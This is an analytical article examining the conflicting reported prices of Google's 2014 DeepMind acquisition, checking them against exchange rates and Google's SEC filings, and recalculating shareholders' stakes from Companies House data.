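The £400 million figure came from British newspapers. City A.M. stated it as fact. The Guardian wrote in *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) that it "understands" Google paid £400 million ($650 million), which in British newspapers usually means that somebody told a reporter in confidence. The Guardian corrected the price at 15:20 on 27 January, according to a note at the end of the article, but the note doesn't give the earlier price.

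All three prices appear in one Independent article, Burrell (2014), *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m*. The price is £400 million in the headline, around £300 million ($500 million) in the first sentence, and £242 million ($400 million) in the web address. The Independent probably raised its figure twice as new reports came in, and changed only the headline the second time.

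Re/code's number was also 400, so somebody may have typed a pound sign instead of a dollar sign. The Guardian's correction makes this less likely, because an editor had looked at the price again and the story gave a separate dollar value. City A.M. also quoted "a person close to the company", but about the quality of the team, not the price.

### How the price changed with the exchange rate

Later writers mostly stated the price without hedging. The BBC's *Demis Hassabis*, from later in 2014, states the £400 million figure as fact, and so does a Financial Times interview with Hassabis that the Greek site Euro2day carried about a year after the sale.

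Other later figures may be the same £400 million converted to dollars at a later exchange rate. *Google's Intelligence Designer*, an article from December 2014, gives $628 million in its introduction and "400 million pounds ($650 million at the time)" a few lines down. For £400 million, the $628 million figure implies a rate of $1.57 to the pound, about the rate when the article came out.

The origin of another common figure, $600 million, is less clear. It appears in *DeepMind and Google*, published in The Economist's sister magazine 1843, and in the article on Pulse. It could be a rounded $628 million, or £400 million converted in 2015, when the pound was for a time close to $1.50. Pulse then converted the $600 million to £463 million, at about $1.30 to the pound, but at the January 2014 rate it was £363 million. If the figure began as £400 million, the two conversions added £63 million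 to the price.

The exchange rate also helps to date the Pulse article, an undated copy of one from the American news site Business Insider. The pound fell to $1.30 only after the Brexit referendum of June 2016. The article uses DeepMind's accounts for 2015, and the 2016 accounts were due by the end of September 2017, so Business Insider probably published it between June 2016 and September 2017.

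At the January 2014 rate, the published prices compare as follows:

| Price | Where it appeared | Converted at $1.653 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million | Re/code, MCV | £242 million |
| $500 million | Mobile Marketing Magazine, Dawn | £302 million |
| $600 million | Pulse, 1843 | £363 million |
| £400 million | The Guardian, City A.M. | $661 million |

### The limit in Google's own accounts

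As a listed company, Google had to report its spending on acquisitions to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Google never gave a price for DeepMind, but its figures for the first three months of 2014 make a price of £400 million unlikely.

According to its *Form 10-Q* (2014), Google bought the thermostat maker Nest for $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2014. All its other acquisitions and purchases of intangible assets that quarter cost about $483 million in cash, or £292 million. DeepMind was probably among them, because its board changed in January and it registered the share transfers in March. Re/code's $400 million is the only price published in January 2014 that fits within that total.

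A cash figure would leave out any shares Google used as part of the payment. But Google also listed what it received for the $483 million: $50 million of cash held by the companies it bought, $33 million of intangible assets such as patents, and $404 million of goodwill (the part of a price that exceeds the value of identifiable assets), minus $4 million of net liabilities it took on.

$50 million + $33 million + $404 million − $4 million = $483 million

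A payment in shares would have made the goodwill larger and the items add up to more than the cash. DeepMind is not recorded elsewhere in the accounts either. Google's goodwill from acquisitions that quarter was $2,754 million, exactly Nest's $2,350 million plus the $404 million.

Google's *Form 10-K* for 2014 also suggests that DeepMind cost less than $661 million. It lists separate prices for Dropcam, a maker of home cameras ($517 million), and Skybox, a satellite imaging company ($478 million). It doesn't name DeepMind, which must be part of the $1,466 million for "other acquisitions". It would be odd for Google to name those two companies and leave out one that cost more than either.

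The £400 million figure could still be right as the total cost of the deal. Buyers of start-ups often promise employees extra money for staying some years, and American accounting rules treat payments that employees lose by leaving as pay for future work, not as part of the purchase price. Reporters may have heard a total that included such payments. The payments would have come to at least $178 million ($661 million less $483 million), or about $3.6 million for each of the 50 or so people who Burrell says worked at DeepMind. That is a lot per person, but not absurd for a purchase that Re/code described as mostly about talent, and much of it could have gone to the founders. The simpler possibility is that the £400 million figure was wrong.

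An outside investor such as Founders Fund would not normally share in money meant to retain staff. The value of its 27.4% stake should therefore be based on what Google paid for the shares, which seems to have been at most $483 million.

### Which reporters had read the register

City A.M. and the Independent both named shareholders in January 2014 without saying where the names came from. City A.M. mentioned "a trust led by" Elon Musk, a detail a reporter is unlikely to have guessed, and the holder on the register is the Elon Musk Revocable Trust. If the trust bought its shares in the 2013 funding round, it should be on the September 2013 list, which had been public since October.

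City A.M. called Founders Fund a small investor, but anyone who read that list closely should have seen that it had about a third of the company. The paper also dated DeepMind's founding to 2011, although the company's file at Companies House begins in September 2010. A reporter may have glanced at one entry on the list, or heard about the trust from somebody who knew the investors.

Burrell named Musk, Thiel and the family of Nick D'Aloisio, a London teenager who had sold a news app to Yahoo the year before. City A.M. named D'Aloisio himself. He was 18 when Google bought DeepMind, so a relative may have held the shares for him. The shareholder list would show whose name they were in.

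Burrell also wrote that DeepMind had moved from Russell Square to Fenchurch Street. Its registered office, Fountain House, is on Fenchurch Street, but City A.M. reported that the company's offices were in Russell Square. A registered office is only an address for official post and can belong to a company's accountants. Burrell may have found the Fenchurch Street address in the register, or in a business directory that copies the register, and assumed that the staff worked there. He cannot have relied on the register for everything, because he, like Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, wrote that Hassabis founded the company in 2012.

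The later article on Pulse is different because it names Companies House as its source and gives share counts that a reader can check.

### What each stake was worth

Pulse valued Founders Fund's stake by multiplying its part of the shares by the price:

4,490,487 ÷ 16,406,358 × $600 million = $164 million

The table does the same for the five largest holdings that Pulse reported. The $483 million column uses the most Google could have paid for the shares, according to its accounts. All the values are calculated and are before tax.

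| Holder | At $400m | At $483m | At $600m | At $650m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | $109.5m | $132.2m | $164.2m | $177.9m |
| Demis Hassabis | $83.8m | $101.1m | $125.6m | $136.1m |
| Mustafa Suleyman | $21.2m | $25.5m | $31.7m | $34.4m |
| Shane Legg | $18.0m | $21.7m | $26.9m | $29.2m |
| Elon Musk Revocable Trust | $12.3m | $14.9m | $18.5m | $20.0m |

Pulse's arithmetic is right, but the $600 million price it used is probably too high for valuing the stakes. With an equal split of $483 million, the fund would have received $32 million less than Pulse calculated. Even at $600 million, the three founders' combined shares were worth $184 million, about $20 million more than the fund's, although Pulse had said the fund's stake was larger.

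Hassabis's figure in the last column has since appeared in print. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, wrote that Google paid $650 million and that Hassabis "netted $136 million". That sum is so close to his percentage of the $650 million that somebody probably did the same multiplication. If so, it is not independent evidence of what he received, and "netted" is wrong because the sum is before tax.

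At a deal value of £400 million, each share was worth £24.38, which is 43 times the price in the first funding round, 6.9 times the price in the second and about 2.5 times the likely price in the third. At Google's upper limit of £292 million, each share was worth £17.81, and the multiples fall to 31, 5.1 and 1.8.

1843 reported a higher return for the earliest backers. It said DeepMind first raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel, and that he and other early investors made 5,000% when Google bought the company for $600 million. The £2 million agrees with the £2.05 million calculated from the filings, but the return does not match them. At the January 2014 exchange rate, $600 million was about £22.13 a share, or 39 times the first-round price. Pulse used a later exchange rate to reach a price of £463 million, which gives 49 times. That is closer to 5,000%, so 1843 may have made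 the same conversion.

Even a correct multiple for the first round would be a poor guide to Founders Fund's overall return, because most of its money went in later. Thiel's £1.4 million would have bought about 2.45 million shares at £0.5714, slightly fewer than the three founders had. The fund's other 2.04 million shares cost about £7.2 million if it bought them in the second round, or about £20.2 million at the likely third-round price. At a takeover price of £400 million, its whole holding was worth £109.5 million, between 5 and 13 times what it had paid.

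### Where multiplying a stake by a price goes wrong

Pulse noted that the founders may have had options as well as shares. Any that people exercised before the sale are already in the total of 16.4 million shares, but a buyer can also pay option holders directly, or give them options over its own shares. If Google had paid for options over another million shares in this way, Founders Fund would have received less:

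4,490,487 ÷ 17,406,358 × $600 million = $154.8 million

That is $9.4 million below Pulse's figure, ignoring what the option holders would have had to pay for their shares.

Standard liquidation preferences, which let investors either take their money back or convert to ordinary shares, would not change the table. Every investor would have converted at a price of about £162 million, and even the £242 million that Re/code reported was well above that. If investors could instead take their money back and also share in the rest, a £400 million sale would have given Hassabis £75.1 million instead of £83.8 million, and Musk's trust £16.0 million instead of £12.3 million.

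The founders' newest shares could have had special terms too. Suppose the founders received the whole December 2013 allotment, and those shares earned money only from the part of the price above £129.6 million, DeepMind's likely value after the third round. At a price of £400 million, the first £129.6 million would be split among the other 13,991,734 shares, at £9.26 each, and the remaining £270.4 million among all 16,406,358, at £16.48 each. Suleyman, who got most of his shares after 2012, would have received £15.8 million instead of £21.2 million.

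The choice of shareholder list can matter more than any of these terms. On the day of the sale, the latest list available was for September 2013, before the December allotment. If the founders then had only their original shares, a reporter who used that list and a price of £400 million would have valued Suleyman's stake at £4.8 million, instead of the £21.2 million that the 2014 list gives. Legg's would have come to £7.5 million instead of £18.0 million, and Hassabis's to £67.9 million instead of £83.8 million. The figure for Founders Fund would have been too high, at £137.2 million instead of £109.5 million.
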